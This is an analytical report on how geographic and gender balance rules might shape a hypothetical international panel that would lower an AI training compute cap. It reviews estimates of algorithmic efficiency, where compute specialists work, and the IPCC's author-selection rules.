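# Geographic and Gender Balance Rules for an International AI Compute Review Body

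## What a compute review body would do and what balance rules ask

A compute review body is a hypothetical international panel of experts that would advise on, or decide, changes to a limit on the computing power used to train artificial intelligence (AI) models. The idea comes from draft treaties that would cap this computing power, with the cap expected to fall as training methods improve. Someone would therefore have to estimate how fast the methods are improving. Few people do such work, and most of them reportedly work in the United States, China and the United Kingdom. International scientific bodies, however, often choose their members under balance rules, which are requirements or aims about members' nationality, region or gender. The usual model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research and seeks a mix of regions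 and genders among its authors. Because no compute review body exists yet, any conclusion about how balance rules would work in one is an inference from bodies in other fields.

### Why a fixed cap weakens

In training, a computer repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside a model until the model performs well. Compute is the amount of calculation this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a rule applies to a model. The European Union's AI Act sets one at 10²⁵ FLOP and treats general-purpose models above it as posing "systemic risk". President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. A compute cap is stricter because training runs may not exceed it.

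*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) collects two reasons from the literature why compute appeals to drafters. Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, and the chips come from a concentrated supply chain that inspectors can watch. Drafters care about capability but use compute as a proxy, because the size of a training run is known in advance, while nobody can confidently predict before training what a model will be able to do.

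The relation between compute and capability keeps changing. Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a given amount of compute yields, so a 3x gain means the same result takes a third of the compute. As efficiency improves, the best model allowed under a fixed cap gets better every year. Barnett (2026) concludes in *The Closing Window* that the cap has to come down once developers can train a dangerous model with less compute than it allows. Barnett adds that as the necessary compute shrinks further, small clusters of chips that no inspector monitors will be enough to train one, until at some point control through compute probably stops working altogether.

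### Who would lower it

An expert-reviewed cap exists only as a proposal. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes banning AI systems above 10²⁴ FLOP and having the parties meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the cap. An international agency, which the parties would still have to negotiate, would be responsible for adjusting it. The draft has no provisions on staffing the agency.

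A much longer draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that wants to halt progress toward superintelligent AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) also starts its cap at 10²⁴ FLOP. Its Coalition Technical Body proposes changes to the cap. In urgent cases the body's Director-General can change the cap at once, but the change lapses after thirty days unless an Executive Council approves it. The council initially consists of the United States and China, and either can veto. The article that creates the technical body lists its divisions and fixes the Director-General's term at four years, but has no rule on the nationality or gender of the staff, including those who estimate the efficiency gains on which the cap depends. The draft does have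 a nationality rule for inspections, since training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need the written approval of inspectors representing both countries.

Existing law offers little guidance here. Scholefield and colleagues found that the EU's act leaves revision of its threshold to the EU AI Office and that Biden's order left it to the Secretary of Commerce. Neither is an international panel. They also cite a proposal to revise thresholds as often as every couple of months, which would leave governments little time to nominate and vet experts between revisions.

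### The cap after two years

Suppose the parties set a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP and instruct the review body to lower it so that the best lawful model stays equally capable. If efficiency grows by a factor *g* each year, the cap after *t* years is 10²⁶ / *g*ᵗ, and nearly all the difficulty is in estimating *g*.

For some time the standard estimate of algorithmic progress was 3x a year, from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). That estimate is now out of date. It is based on models from 2012 to 2023 and covers only pre-training, the initial phase in which a model learns from a large body of data. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports the underlying result, which is that the necessary compute halved every 8.4 months across 231 models, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This is equivalent to 2.7x a year, with a range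 from 1.8x to 6.3x.

Two higher estimates appeared in December 2025. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), a study by Google DeepMind and Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimated 6x. Aaron Scher of MIRI looked at models from 2023 to 2025 in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) and got 16x or 60x, depending on how he combined his results. A later Epoch AI newsletter essay, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, surveys all of these estimates and settles on 10x, with an 80% interval from 2x to 50x. Its author says this is a personal guess that might change from day to day.

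| Source of the rate | Efficiency gain per year | Cap after two years (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 3x | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | 6x | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
| Epoch AI newsletter essay | 10x | 1.0 × 10²⁴ |
| MIRI, median | 16x | 3.9 × 10²³ |
| MIRI, weighted mean | 60x | 2.8 × 10²² |

After two years, a cap that falls 16x a year would be 28 times lower than one that falls 3x a year, and 16x is the lower of Scher's two readings. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-V3, from a Chinese company, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and that training gpt-oss-120B, from the American company OpenAI, took about 5 × 10²⁴. By then, a developer could still lawfully train either model again under the 3x cap. Under the 6x cap both would be illegal, though DeepSeek-V3 would exceed it only slightly. Under the 16x cap, DeepSeek-V3 would use roughly eight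 times the permitted compute and gpt-oss-120B roughly thirteen times.

A good part of the spread comes from choices that an analyst has to make, so better data may not settle the matter soon. For the 6x figure, for example, Ho and colleagues gave each model a capability score *C* from its results on many tests and related it to training compute *F* by *C* = *k* log *F* + *b*, where *k* is how much capability rises with extra compute and *b* captures the quality of the algorithms and data. They estimated *k* from three families of Meta's LLaMA models, since the models within a family share one recipe and differ in size. Then they measured how fast *b* rose among leading models. A rise of 0.297 a year and an average *k* of 0.168 give e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

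The three families give very different results, however. The first LLaMA family yields 5x a year, the second 4x and LLaMA 3.1 20x. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the last result but kept it because they had no strong reason to discard it. A panel could defensibly use only one of the older families, which would put the two-year cap between 4 × 10²⁴ and 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or only LLaMA 3.1, which would put it at 2.5 × 10²³. Google DeepMind, whose own training runs a cap would restrict, paid for the study and employs two of its five authors. A suspicious government would bring this up, although it isn't evidence of bias.

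Scher's method is simpler. He took the models that reached a given score with less compute than any before them, fitted a line through them and measured its slope. Each line has so few models that the slope can be extreme. The Epoch AI essay mentions that GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 with similar performance and about a fifth of the training compute. Taken literally, that implies a gain of 5¹² a year, or about 240 million. Nobody believes that estimate, but someone also has to judge which less extreme ones to reject.

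According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), improvements increasingly come from post-training, the refinement of a model after its initial training. Developers publish little about the compute they spend on post-training, so existing estimates only partly capture its effect.

The formula may also be wrong, since it applies one *g* to training runs of every size. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM design. The Transformer's efficiency advantage was 6.3x at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26x at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. The experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, far below any cap under discussion, so applying the result to large models requires a long extrapolation. If the result holds there, a rate measured on small models would be wrong for a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP.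 *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists efficiency estimates at several scales among the data that researchers would ideally have.

### The skills the work needs

A specialist here is someone who can produce or check estimates of training compute or algorithmic efficiency. Most AI experts are not specialists in this sense, and specialists' work itself requires several different skills.

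When a developer doesn't publish a figure for training compute, analysts estimate it from the size of the model and its training data, or from the number of chips, their speed and how long they ran. Estimates also need an agreed unit. Miotti counts 32-bit operations, while Scher and colleagues count 16-bit equivalents or the raw total, whichever is higher.

Measuring efficiency takes statistics and a close knowledge of how developers train models. Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one, is a good test of that knowledge. DistilBERT, an early case, kept 97% of the large model's capability with 3% of its training compute. An analyst who counts only the small model's compute will see an enormous gain in efficiency, but the small model could not have existed without the large one. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out. An analysis for a cap should arguably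 include them, because the large models already exist and anyone with access to them can distil them.

The body would need to forecast progress because a cap has to hold until the next review. Scher expects a 20x gain over the coming year, with an 80% interval from 2x to 200x. Sudden jumps make forecasting harder. In the 2024 study, the Transformer alone accounts for a 7.2x gain, equal to about two years of ordinary progress.

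Scher and colleagues calculate that sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, need about a week to perform 10²² FLOP and two years to perform 10²⁴. The same chips would reach the 16x cap of 3.9 × 10²³ FLOP in a little over nine months. Sixteen chips is the largest cluster that Scher and colleagues' draft leaves unmonitored, so a body that lowered the cap this far would have to consider lowering the cluster limit too.

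Finally, the body would judge whether the evidence as a whole supports changing the cap. Members would have to weigh wide uncertainty intervals against the harms of a cap that is too loose or too tight. A statistician or an experienced reviewer from another regulated field could plausibly do this without ever having estimated a training run. The drawbacks of a balance rule depend heavily on how many seats need a specialist and how many need only this kind of judgement.

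### What a balance rule can demand

Balance rules can set quotas, which a body must meet, or aims, which it must pursue and report on. Under a quota of 40% women, a body with 35% has broken the rule and has to make new appointments. If the 40% is an aim, the same body complies as long as it tried to reach that figure and publishes the result.

Rules about geography also need a way of assigning people to countries, such as by citizenship or by their employer's location. An Indian citizen at a London laboratory would count for India under the first method and for the United Kingdom under the second. The choice of method can matter more than the percentage in the rule when a specialty is concentrated in a few countries. If people are counted by citizenship, a body can satisfy the rule with members who all work in the same three countries. If they are counted by employer's location, the body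 has to recruit from other countries, even if there is no one there to recruit.

Supporters of balance rules claim that balance makes governments more willing to accept the body's estimates. A government whose companies must cancel training runs will want to know who produced the estimate, and if the estimators all come from the countries with the largest AI companies, it may suspect them of protecting those companies. This is plausible, but powerful states could also secure acceptance through their influence. Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China to draw nearly all other states into a coalition led by the two in this way. A state with a veto over the cap also has little need for a compatriot on the panel. The claim is strongest for middle-sized countries that have their own AI developers but no veto.

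Critics answer that balance rules reduce technical depth, since a seat reserved for a region without specialists goes to somebody who cannot check the estimates. Specialists themselves disagree 28-fold, but I think the evidence from the LLaMA families and from distillation shows that their expertise is still useful. A panel without specialists could only average 3x and 16x, whereas a specialist can explain why the two differ and which is relevant to a cap. This shows that the body needs some specialists, but not that every member must be one.

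Each claim applies differently to geography and to gender. The case for geographic balance rests largely on states being the parties to a treaty. They bear its costs and can refuse to comply, and members from different countries may also know local developers and read their documents in the original. No delegation represents women or men the way one represents a state, so the case for gender balance rests instead on fair access to influential posts and on the waste of passing over qualified people. The practical demands also differ. Geographic balance under a workplace count may require specialists in countries that have none, and training them takes years and money. To improve gender balance, a body can look for more women in the institutions where specialists already work, though it is limited by the share of women among those specialists.

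## Where compute and efficiency specialists work

Someone with a laptop can estimate the size of a training run on another continent, and a country with many data centres may have nobody who publishes on efficiency. The locations of specialists, hardware and model developers therefore need separate figures. The claim that specialists work mostly in the United States, China and the United Kingdom sounds right partly because the first two have most of the chips and train most of the leading models. Good figures exist for hardware and models, but nobody seems to keep any for specialists, so this section has to rely on a small count of authors.

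### Where the chips are

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) reports that the United States had about 75% of the computing performance in its dataset in March 2025, and China had 15%. The United Kingdom, Germany and Japan, traditionally strong in supercomputing, had marginal shares. The dataset covers only an estimated 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer performance, though Pilz and colleagues believe the split between countries is broadly representative.

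In 2026 Epoch AI took another approach, using customs records and production data to work out where chips had ended up. Its *Geopolitics of AI* puts 72% of the AI compute acquired since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. The lower figure for China doesn't mean its share fell, because the earlier method added up known systems on a single date and this one adds up several years of deliveries.

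China's share is also the less certain of the two. The Federal Reserve (2026), which charted Epoch AI's data on computing clusters, treats the Chinese numbers as lower bounds because so little is public about the country's infrastructure. Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents (computing power expressed as a number of Nvidia H100 chips) into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate is 660,000, roughly a third of all the compute in China. That would give China about 2 million in total, or 12% of the 17.1 million that Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives for the world. China's share would be about 9% on the lowest smuggling estimate and about 17% on the highest, far below the United States' share in either case.

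A chip may be located in one country and controlled from another. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, all American companies, together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. American export rules generally allow Chinese customers to rent chips in data centres abroad, and Epoch AI leaves these rentals out of its smuggling estimates. For a review body, hardware shares are mostly useful for judging which countries' companies a cap would restrict, and are little help in finding reviewers.

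### Where the leading models come from

Stanford HAI counted 50 notable AI models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China and 5 from South Korea. The United Kingdom, France, Canada and Hong Kong had one each. A model counts for every country in which an author's institution is based, so some models count twice. The list of models comes from Epoch AI, whose staff select them by hand for technical advances, historical importance or citations. A Chinese or Korean model that attracted little attention in English could easily be missing from it.

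One British model seems too few for the country where Google DeepMind has its headquarters. Stanford HAI's tally by organisation counts DeepMind's work under Google, which had 12 notable models in 2025, and doesn't separate work in London from work in California. Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* (2026) follows a different rule and assigns each system above 10²³ FLOP to the country of its primary organisation, so a British team that contributes to a project led from the United States adds nothing to the British total.

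Figures for 2026 are still incomplete. A chart by the writer Dror Poleg, which uses Epoch AI's list up to August 2026, attributes nearly all the estimated training compute of frontier models to the United States and China. It divides a multinational model's compute equally among its countries to avoid double counting. The usual claim is therefore right about the United States and China for both models and hardware, but the United Kingdom could belong in it only because of its specialists.

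### A count of authors

The count covers five works from a list of fifteen, the only ones with a confirmed employer for every author. All fifteen are in English, date from 2024 to 2026, and deal with training compute, efficiency or compute thresholds. The five counted were picked at the outset, one of them because it is Chinese, and searches supplied the other ten. The five are the benchmark study by Ho and colleagues; Scher's post for MIRI; the supercomputer dataset; *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025), on falling AI prices; and *Densing Law of LLMs* (Xiao, Cai and colleagues, 2024), on how much capability developers fit into a model of a given size.

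Five of the ten works outside the count also measure or forecast something:

- *Algorithmic progress in language models*
- *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*
- *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*
- *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026)
- *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025)

The other five are mainly about policy:

- *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024)
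- *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024)
- *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025)
- *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025)
- *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025)

A count that included the policy works would mix specialists with other experts.

The table assigns each author to the country where their employer is headquartered. An author with employers in two countries counts as half in each.

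| Work | Authors' employers | United States | China | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Epoch AI (3), Google DeepMind (2) | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Massachusetts Institute of Technology (4) | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Pilz and colleagues | Georgetown University (1), Epoch AI (2), Epoch AI and the Centre for the Governance of AI (1) | 3.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| MIRI | MIRI (1) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
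| Xiao and colleagues | Tsinghua University (5), ModelBest (5) | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Total | 24 authors | 11.5 | 10 | 2.5 |

The United States has 48% of the listed authors, China 42% and the United Kingdom 10%. These percentages depend heavily on how works are counted and chosen. If each work counts equally, regardless of its number of authors, the American share rises to 70% and the Chinese share drops to 20%. The list deliberately included one Chinese paper, without which China's share would be zero. The 42% therefore cannot be used to estimate China's share of the field, though the paper does show that China has a team able to do this kind of work.

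The American total of 11.5 is also uncertain. Epoch AI is an American organisation, but some of its staff work remotely from other countries, and its authors make up almost half of that total. If all of them lived abroad, the American total would fall to 6. The British total would fall to half an author if the two Google DeepMind researchers work in California. A treaty that counted people by workplace would have the same problem, and would have to say whether workplace means where the employer is registered or where the employee works.

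Five works cannot show that other countries have no specialists. A Korean or French group that publishes in its own language, or writes confidential reports for its government, would not appear among them. Being named on a paper also doesn't prove that someone could check another person's estimate, since large teams divide the labour. A longer list of papers may also overstate the number of people in the field. Of the ten works on the full list that measure or forecast something, Anson Ho is lead author of two and Hans Gundlach of another two.

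Broader data give some idea of who could do the work. Stanford HAI reports that China publishes the most AI papers of any country and produced 41 of the 100 most-cited papers in 2024, up from 33 in 2021. A research community of that size probably has more than one team able to measure efficiency. The data on leading AI authors and inventors exclude China, but show about 220,500 in the United States, 50,500 in India, 48,500 in Germany and 34,400 in the United Kingdom. Few of these people specialize in compute or efficiency, but many have the statistics and programming skills that specialists build on.

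A few organisations, mostly American, produce the best-known published estimates. China has capable specialists, but their number is unknown and they are largely absent from the English-language debate on caps. The British contribution comes from a handful of researchers, and no figure puts the United Kingdom clearly ahead of Germany or Canada in this specialty.

### What the main groups measure

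Epoch AI covers the widest range. It maintains databases of models, chips, data centres and test results, and most of the statistics in this field depend on them. Stanford HAI and Our World in Data use its model counts, the Federal Reserve uses its cluster data, and the price study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) uses its test scores. A review body could therefore have members from twenty countries who all rely on one American organisation's data, and balance among the members would not correct an error in that data.

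Building such a database involves a lot of searching. Pilz and colleagues went through company announcements, existing lists of supercomputers and search results, then looked up each system's owner, starting date, and number and type of chips. They found about half of the systems that developers had used for the 25 largest training runs. Google's own chips were hard to trace because Google says little about where it installs them. A member who reads Chinese would find Chinese systems more easily.

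MIT FutureTech, a research group in Cambridge, Massachusetts, uses prices to study efficiency. Gundlach and colleagues collected AI model prices from April 2024 to November 2025 and calculated the cost of reaching a given score on a test. They also analyzed open-weight models separately, because anyone can download and run these models, and competition should keep the price of running them close to the cost. After adjusting for falling hardware prices, they attributed the remaining decline, about 3x a year, to better algorithms. But this measures the efficiency of running models, while a cap would restrict training, which can be expensive even for a model that is cheap to run.

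Other researchers rely heavily on this one figure. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* pools four measures of efficiency progress, giving the MIT price result half of the total weight and each of the others a sixth. But specialists in this small group also reach different results. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach's team tested a series of innovations at a scale of 10¹⁵ FLOP and found a combined gain of about 7.9x, while the standard estimate from 2024 implies 22,000x over a decade.

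METR, a Californian non-profit, measures AI capability by timing how long people need for tasks and then finding the length of task that an AI system can complete at a given success rate. These task lengths don't measure training compute, but they can be used to check capability scores from other sources. Ho and colleagues compared their scores with METR's task lengths and found a close relation, with an R² of 0.85 (1 would be a perfect fit). METR's staff would be useful to a body that had to decide whether a cap still held capability constant, even if none of them had ever estimated the compute used in a training run.

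The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), in the United Kingdom, works mainly on how to design rules. Lennart Heim, who co-authored the supercomputer dataset and *Training Compute Thresholds*, held posts at both GovAI and Epoch AI. *Training Compute Thresholds* considers when and how governments should update a threshold, and discusses replacing raw compute with "effective compute", which adjusts for better algorithms. RAND, an American policy research organisation, studies compute largely as a matter of national security, including export controls on chips. None of the five works in the count lists RAND or METR as an author's employer, though an author may have held a post there that the work doesn't mention.

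A review body's rule determines how many of these groups it needs. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* examines thresholds set relative to the largest model trained so far, such as one that covers any model trained with at least a tenth of that model's compute. To apply such a rule, a body needs good estimates of compute but no estimates of efficiency. To apply a cap that must hold capability constant, it needs both, and far fewer specialists publish estimates of efficiency than of compute.

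The Chinese team combines a university with a company. Tsinghua University is in Beijing, and ModelBest develops the MiniCPM family of small language models. Xiao and colleagues wanted to know how much capability developers pack into each parameter, the adjustable numbers inside a model. They trained six small reference models with between 5 million and 800 million parameters and worked out from these, with the help of larger open models, how test scores rise with size. For any other model they could then calculate its effective size, meaning the number of parameters the reference design would need for the same score. Density is the effective size divided by the actual size:

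ρ = N_effective / N_actual

Among 29 open models, the highest density doubled about every 3.3 months, or roughly 12x a year. Using this number in the formula for a cap would be a mistake, because the density formula ignores how much data the model under test was trained on. Training compute depends on both model size and data. It is approximately 6 × *N* × *D*, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the amount of training data. Xiao and colleagues give the example of a MiniCPM model that matches Mistral-7B with about 35% of the parameters. If its developers trained it on three times as much data, they saved hardly any compute. The model is also a ModelBest product, so a sceptical government could object to the example much as it might to Google DeepMind's funding of the 6x estimate.

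*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* later tested 100 open-weight models and found that this result did not extend to factual knowledge. If density had doubled every three and a half months for factual knowledge as well, models of a fixed size should have gained about 15 percentage points a year, but the actual gain was indistinguishable from zero. Models of a given size had become better at reasoning without storing more facts. A review body would have to decide which of these abilities its cap is meant to hold constant, and specialists from several countries could reasonably disagree.

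Still, the Tsinghua team's skills are close to what the body needs. It has trained models at several scales, fitted curves to the results and converted test scores into an equivalent amount of some input. Chinese engineers may also know things that foreigners would have to guess. Huawei's chips now provide more AI compute in China than Nvidia's, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, but that ranking uses the chips' rated speed, which may differ from their speed in practice. An analyst who estimates the compute used in a training run from the number of chips and the days they ran needs to know that difference, and the engineers who operate Huawei's chips every day can measure it.

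### The missing laboratory staff

People at the companies that train leading models probably know more about efficiency than anyone else. They can look up how much compute a run used, and they know which experiments failed and how much each change to the training recipe helped. They publish very little of this in journals, because a method that halves the compute needed is worth a great deal to a competitor.

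The companies used to disclose more. In 2020, OpenAI published *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, an early study in the field, which expressed the hope that reporting efficiency gains would become a norm. By 2025, according to Stanford HAI, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclosed parameter counts, training data size or training duration for several of their largest models. Developers released 80 of that year's 95 notable models without the training code.

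Outsiders have to estimate missing compute figures, and one of their methods can mislead anyone studying efficiency. When Epoch AI knows neither the hardware nor the design of a model, it can infer the model's compute by comparing its test scores with those of models whose compute is known. This is reasonable for a database of model sizes but circular for an efficiency estimate, because it assumes in advance how much capability a given amount of compute produces. A careful analyst would leave out such models, which may well include some of the most advanced. Developers also disclose little about their training data, though the Epoch AI essay *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most of the gain in efficiency might come from better data.

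Seven of the 24 authors in the count work for Google DeepMind or ModelBest, but the count misses specialists whose companies don't publish their results. Most of them probably work where the leading developers are. OpenAI had 19 notable models in 2025, Google 12 and the Chinese company Alibaba 11, so a full census would likely add many specialists in the United States and China and a smaller group at Google DeepMind in London. It would add far fewer in India, Brazil or Nigeria. A body that wanted these specialists as members would also have to deal with their employers' interest in a loose cap.

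### Women in the field

No published figure seems to exist for the share of women among compute and efficiency specialists, or on the teams in the count. Guessing gender from names would be a poor substitute because it often misclassifies people, and many Chinese names lose their clues to gender when written in the Latin alphabet.

The nearest available data cover AI research in general. According to Stanford HAI, women made up 27.7% of leading AI authors and inventors in the United States in 2025 and 27.4% in the United Kingdom. Among the 21 countries included, the share was highest in Saudi Arabia (32.3%) and lowest in Japan (17.5%). The data exclude China, one of the two countries that matter most here. In almost every country, women's share has stayed flat since 2010 while the field has grown enormously, which is a reason to doubt that growth alone will bring balance.

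The share among specialists could be higher or lower than these figures. If it is the same as the American one and a body wants women in 40% of its specialist seats, each woman in the pool would have to be about 1.7 times as likely as each man to get a seat. A body choosing from thousands of candidates for a few seats could easily achieve that without lowering its standard, but one with only a few dozen candidates, some of whom will decline or have a conflict of interest, could run out of women to ask.

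## How the IPCC selects its authors

Every five to seven years, the IPCC recruits several hundred volunteers to read the published literature on climate change and write a report on it. Its member governments then discuss and accept the report. The IPCC does no research of its own. A compute review body would have a narrower subject and far less time, but it would also need experts whom both scientists and governments trust. The IPCC publishes enough about its authors for outsiders to compare their makeup with its balance rule.

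### From nomination to appointment

The IPCC (2013) sets out the procedure in Appendix A to the principles that govern its work. A scoping meeting drafts an outline, and the Panel, which consists of the member governments, decides whether to go ahead with the report. The co-chairs of a working group then ask governments and observer organisations (universities, charities and other bodies that the Panel admits to its sessions) to nominate authors. The three working groups cover the physical science, impacts and adaptation, and mitigation (cutting emissions or removing greenhouse gases from the air).

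Each government has a focal point, often its environment ministry or weather service, that collects applications. Scientists can put themselves forward or have someone else do it. Tandon (2025), in *IPCC’s seventh assessment has record-high representation from global south*, explains that the focal point sends only a subset of these names to the IPCC. How strictly it selects varies by country, and a government could use this step to favor experts sympathetic to its policies. *The Order of Scientific Assessment* links the number of authors a country gets to how much effort its government puts into nominating them, citing Australia and New Zealand, which had five times the global average in the first four assessments.

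Each working group has a Bureau of elected scientists, led by two co-chairs, which makes the final choice of authors. It appoints them from the nomination lists but may also add people it knows through their publications. One co-chair of every working group must come from a developing country. Because this is a true quota, the geographic rule is stricter for the people who choose the authors than for the authors themselves.

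Standring and Lidskog (2021), in *(How) Does Diversity Still Matter for the IPCC?*, interviewed authors, co-chairs and support staff about how selection works in practice. One interviewee described three rounds. The first was a plain vote to pick the best-qualified scientists. In the second, the technical support unit, a small staff assisting each working group, proposed names to improve regional balance and diversity, which filled the team to perhaps 80%. The selectors then used the remaining places for disciplines still missing. Other working groups have their own methods, so this account may not be typical. But it shows that a body can secure its specialists first and work on balance afterwards, even though Appendix A lists expertise and balance in the same sentence.

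Publications matter at every stage of selection. The InterAcademy Partnership (2025), a network of science academies, told prospective nominees from developing countries that relevant peer-reviewed publications were the most important factor in their selection. A compute body could not simply adopt that test, because a panel that insisted on journal articles would turn away some of the people it most needed. Scher published his estimate of algorithmic progress as a post, and the 10x estimate comes from a newsletter essay.

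Finally, the Bureau reports to the Panel on how it chose the authors and how far it met the aims. Governments give general guidance and review the selection, but Appendix A sets no penalty for failing to meet them.

The IPCC takes months to select its authors. For the seventh assessment, governments agreed the outlines in February 2025, nominations followed in April, the IPCC announced the authors in August, and they first met in December. A body that revised a compute cap every couple of months could not recruit new members for each revision. It would need standing members, and any geographic or gender imbalance among them would last for their whole term.

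### A rule with one number

The balance rule is in section 4.3.2 of Appendix A. It covers the lead authors and coordinating lead authors of a chapter, a report or its summary. The composition of this group "shall aim to reflect" four things:

- "the range of scientific, technical and socio-economic views and expertise";
- "geographical representation", with an appropriate share for developed countries, developing countries and countries with economies in transition (mostly former Soviet and Balkan states), and "there should be at least one and normally two or more from developing countries";
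- newcomers alongside people who have worked for the IPCC before;
- "gender balance".

Only the second item contains a number, and its wording is weak. "Should" makes including one developing-country author a recommendation, and "normally" allows exceptions to including two. "Shall aim" applies to the whole list, so a Bureau that searched for a developing-country author and found nobody suitable would still have complied. Gender has no number, so the Bureau only has to try to achieve balance and report the result.

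The minimum of two authors is also low. Two authors make up 13% of a chapter team of fifteen, whereas developing and transition countries now supply about half of all IPCC authors. Something other than the minimum must have raised their share this far, perhaps pressure from governments, the preferences of successive Bureaux or the growth of climate research in countries such as China, India and Brazil.

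Lead authors may enlist contributing authors to help with particular passages, and section 4.3.2 sets no balance aim for these contributors. A specialist who is denied a seat because the team already has too many Europeans can therefore still contribute. A compute body could likewise bring in someone who understands, say, the training of distilled models, without giving that person a vote on the cap.

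Whether China counts as a developing country matters a lot for a compute body. The IPCC's *Guidance on Developed and Developing Countries Categories* (2023) classifies it as one, along with South Korea, Singapore, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. The IPCC's secretariat wrote this guidance for Bureau elections, not for choosing authors. It took its lists from the annex to a UN economic report because the UN's lawyers had confirmed that no general definition existed. Section 4.3.2 has no list of its own, but it would be odd for the IPCC to treat China as developing when electing a co-chair but not when appointing an author.

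A compute body that copied section 4.3.2 could fill every seat from the United States, China and the United Kingdom, because two Chinese specialists would satisfy the rule's only numerical requirement, the minimum for developing countries. The body would lose no technical depth, but it would have no members from India, Brazil or Nigeria. Their governments could object, probably rightly, that such a panel ignores the broader aim of geographical representation, but they could not cite a numerical requirement that it had failed to meet.

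### What the rule has produced

Men from North America and Western Europe dominated the IPCC's first assessment, published in 1990, and only 8% of its authors were women. By the sixth, completed in 2023, a third were women. The table compares the sixth assessment with the seventh, due by late 2029. Most of the figures come from the IPCC, and those for the United States come from Tandon.

| | Sixth assessment | Seventh assessment |
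|---|---|---|
| Nominees | 2,858 | 3,771 |
| Experts appointed | 721 | 664 |
| Appointed, as a share of nominees | 25% | 18% |
| From developing or transition countries | 44% | 51% |
| Women | 33% | 46% |
| Working in the United States | 74 | 55 |

The share of experts from developing and transition countries rose mostly because the number from developed countries fell. Based on the percentages, the number from developing and transition countries grew only from about 317 in the sixth assessment to 339 in the seventh, while the number from developed countries dropped from about 404 to 325. By contrast, the number of women rose from about 238 to 305 even though the team shrank.

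The IPCC's *Progress Reports* (2026) put the share of women in the sixth assessment at 44%, which would make the recent gain trivial. The lower figure of about a third is more likely to be right, since other counts agree with it. The IPCC's announcement gives 44% as the share of authors from developing and transition countries in the same assessment, so somebody may have copied the wrong number.

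Women's share also differs by subject. In the seventh assessment it is 51.8% in the working group on impacts and adaptation, 43% in physical science and 41.6% in mitigation. Compute estimation, which uses curve-fitting and hardware data, is closer to physical science and mitigation than to impacts and adaptation. Even 41.6% is a good result without a quota, and a compute body might not match it, mainly because its pool of candidates may be too small. The IPCC had nearly six nominees for every place. A compute body with twenty seats would need about 114 candidates to have as much choice, and the field may not contain that many specialists.

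The geographic balance of IPCC authors depends on whether they are counted by workplace or by citizenship. Tandon found that 42% of authors in the seventh assessment work at institutions in the global south, a record, while 50% are citizens of countries there, a difference of about fifty people. She defines the global south as Latin America, Africa, Asia without Japan, and Oceania without Australia and New Zealand. The United Kingdom has the most authors by workplace, with 59, but 28 of them are citizens of other countries, including Kenya, Chile and Spain. Nine of the 29 Indian citizens work abroad. Saudi Arabia, by contrast, has 13 authors by workplace and only five by citizenship.

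The difference seems to be even larger for Africa. The IPCC's regional breakdown gives Africa 15.7% of the authors, or about 104 people, but Tandon counts only around 70 who work there. The IPCC doesn't explain how it assigns people to regions, but its overall share for developing and transition countries is close to Tandon's figure by citizenship, which suggests it also uses citizenship. If so, roughly a third of its African authors work outside Africa. IPCC scientists told Carbon Brief, the climate news site that published Tandon's analysis, that experts from the global south often find it easier to apply through northern institutions.

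Both counting methods obscure how few authors come from the poorest countries. Countries that the World Bank classes as low-income or lower-middle-income, a group that includes India, supplied 14% of authors in the sixth assessment. A count by workplace for the seventh assessment gives Australia 34 authors and China 29.

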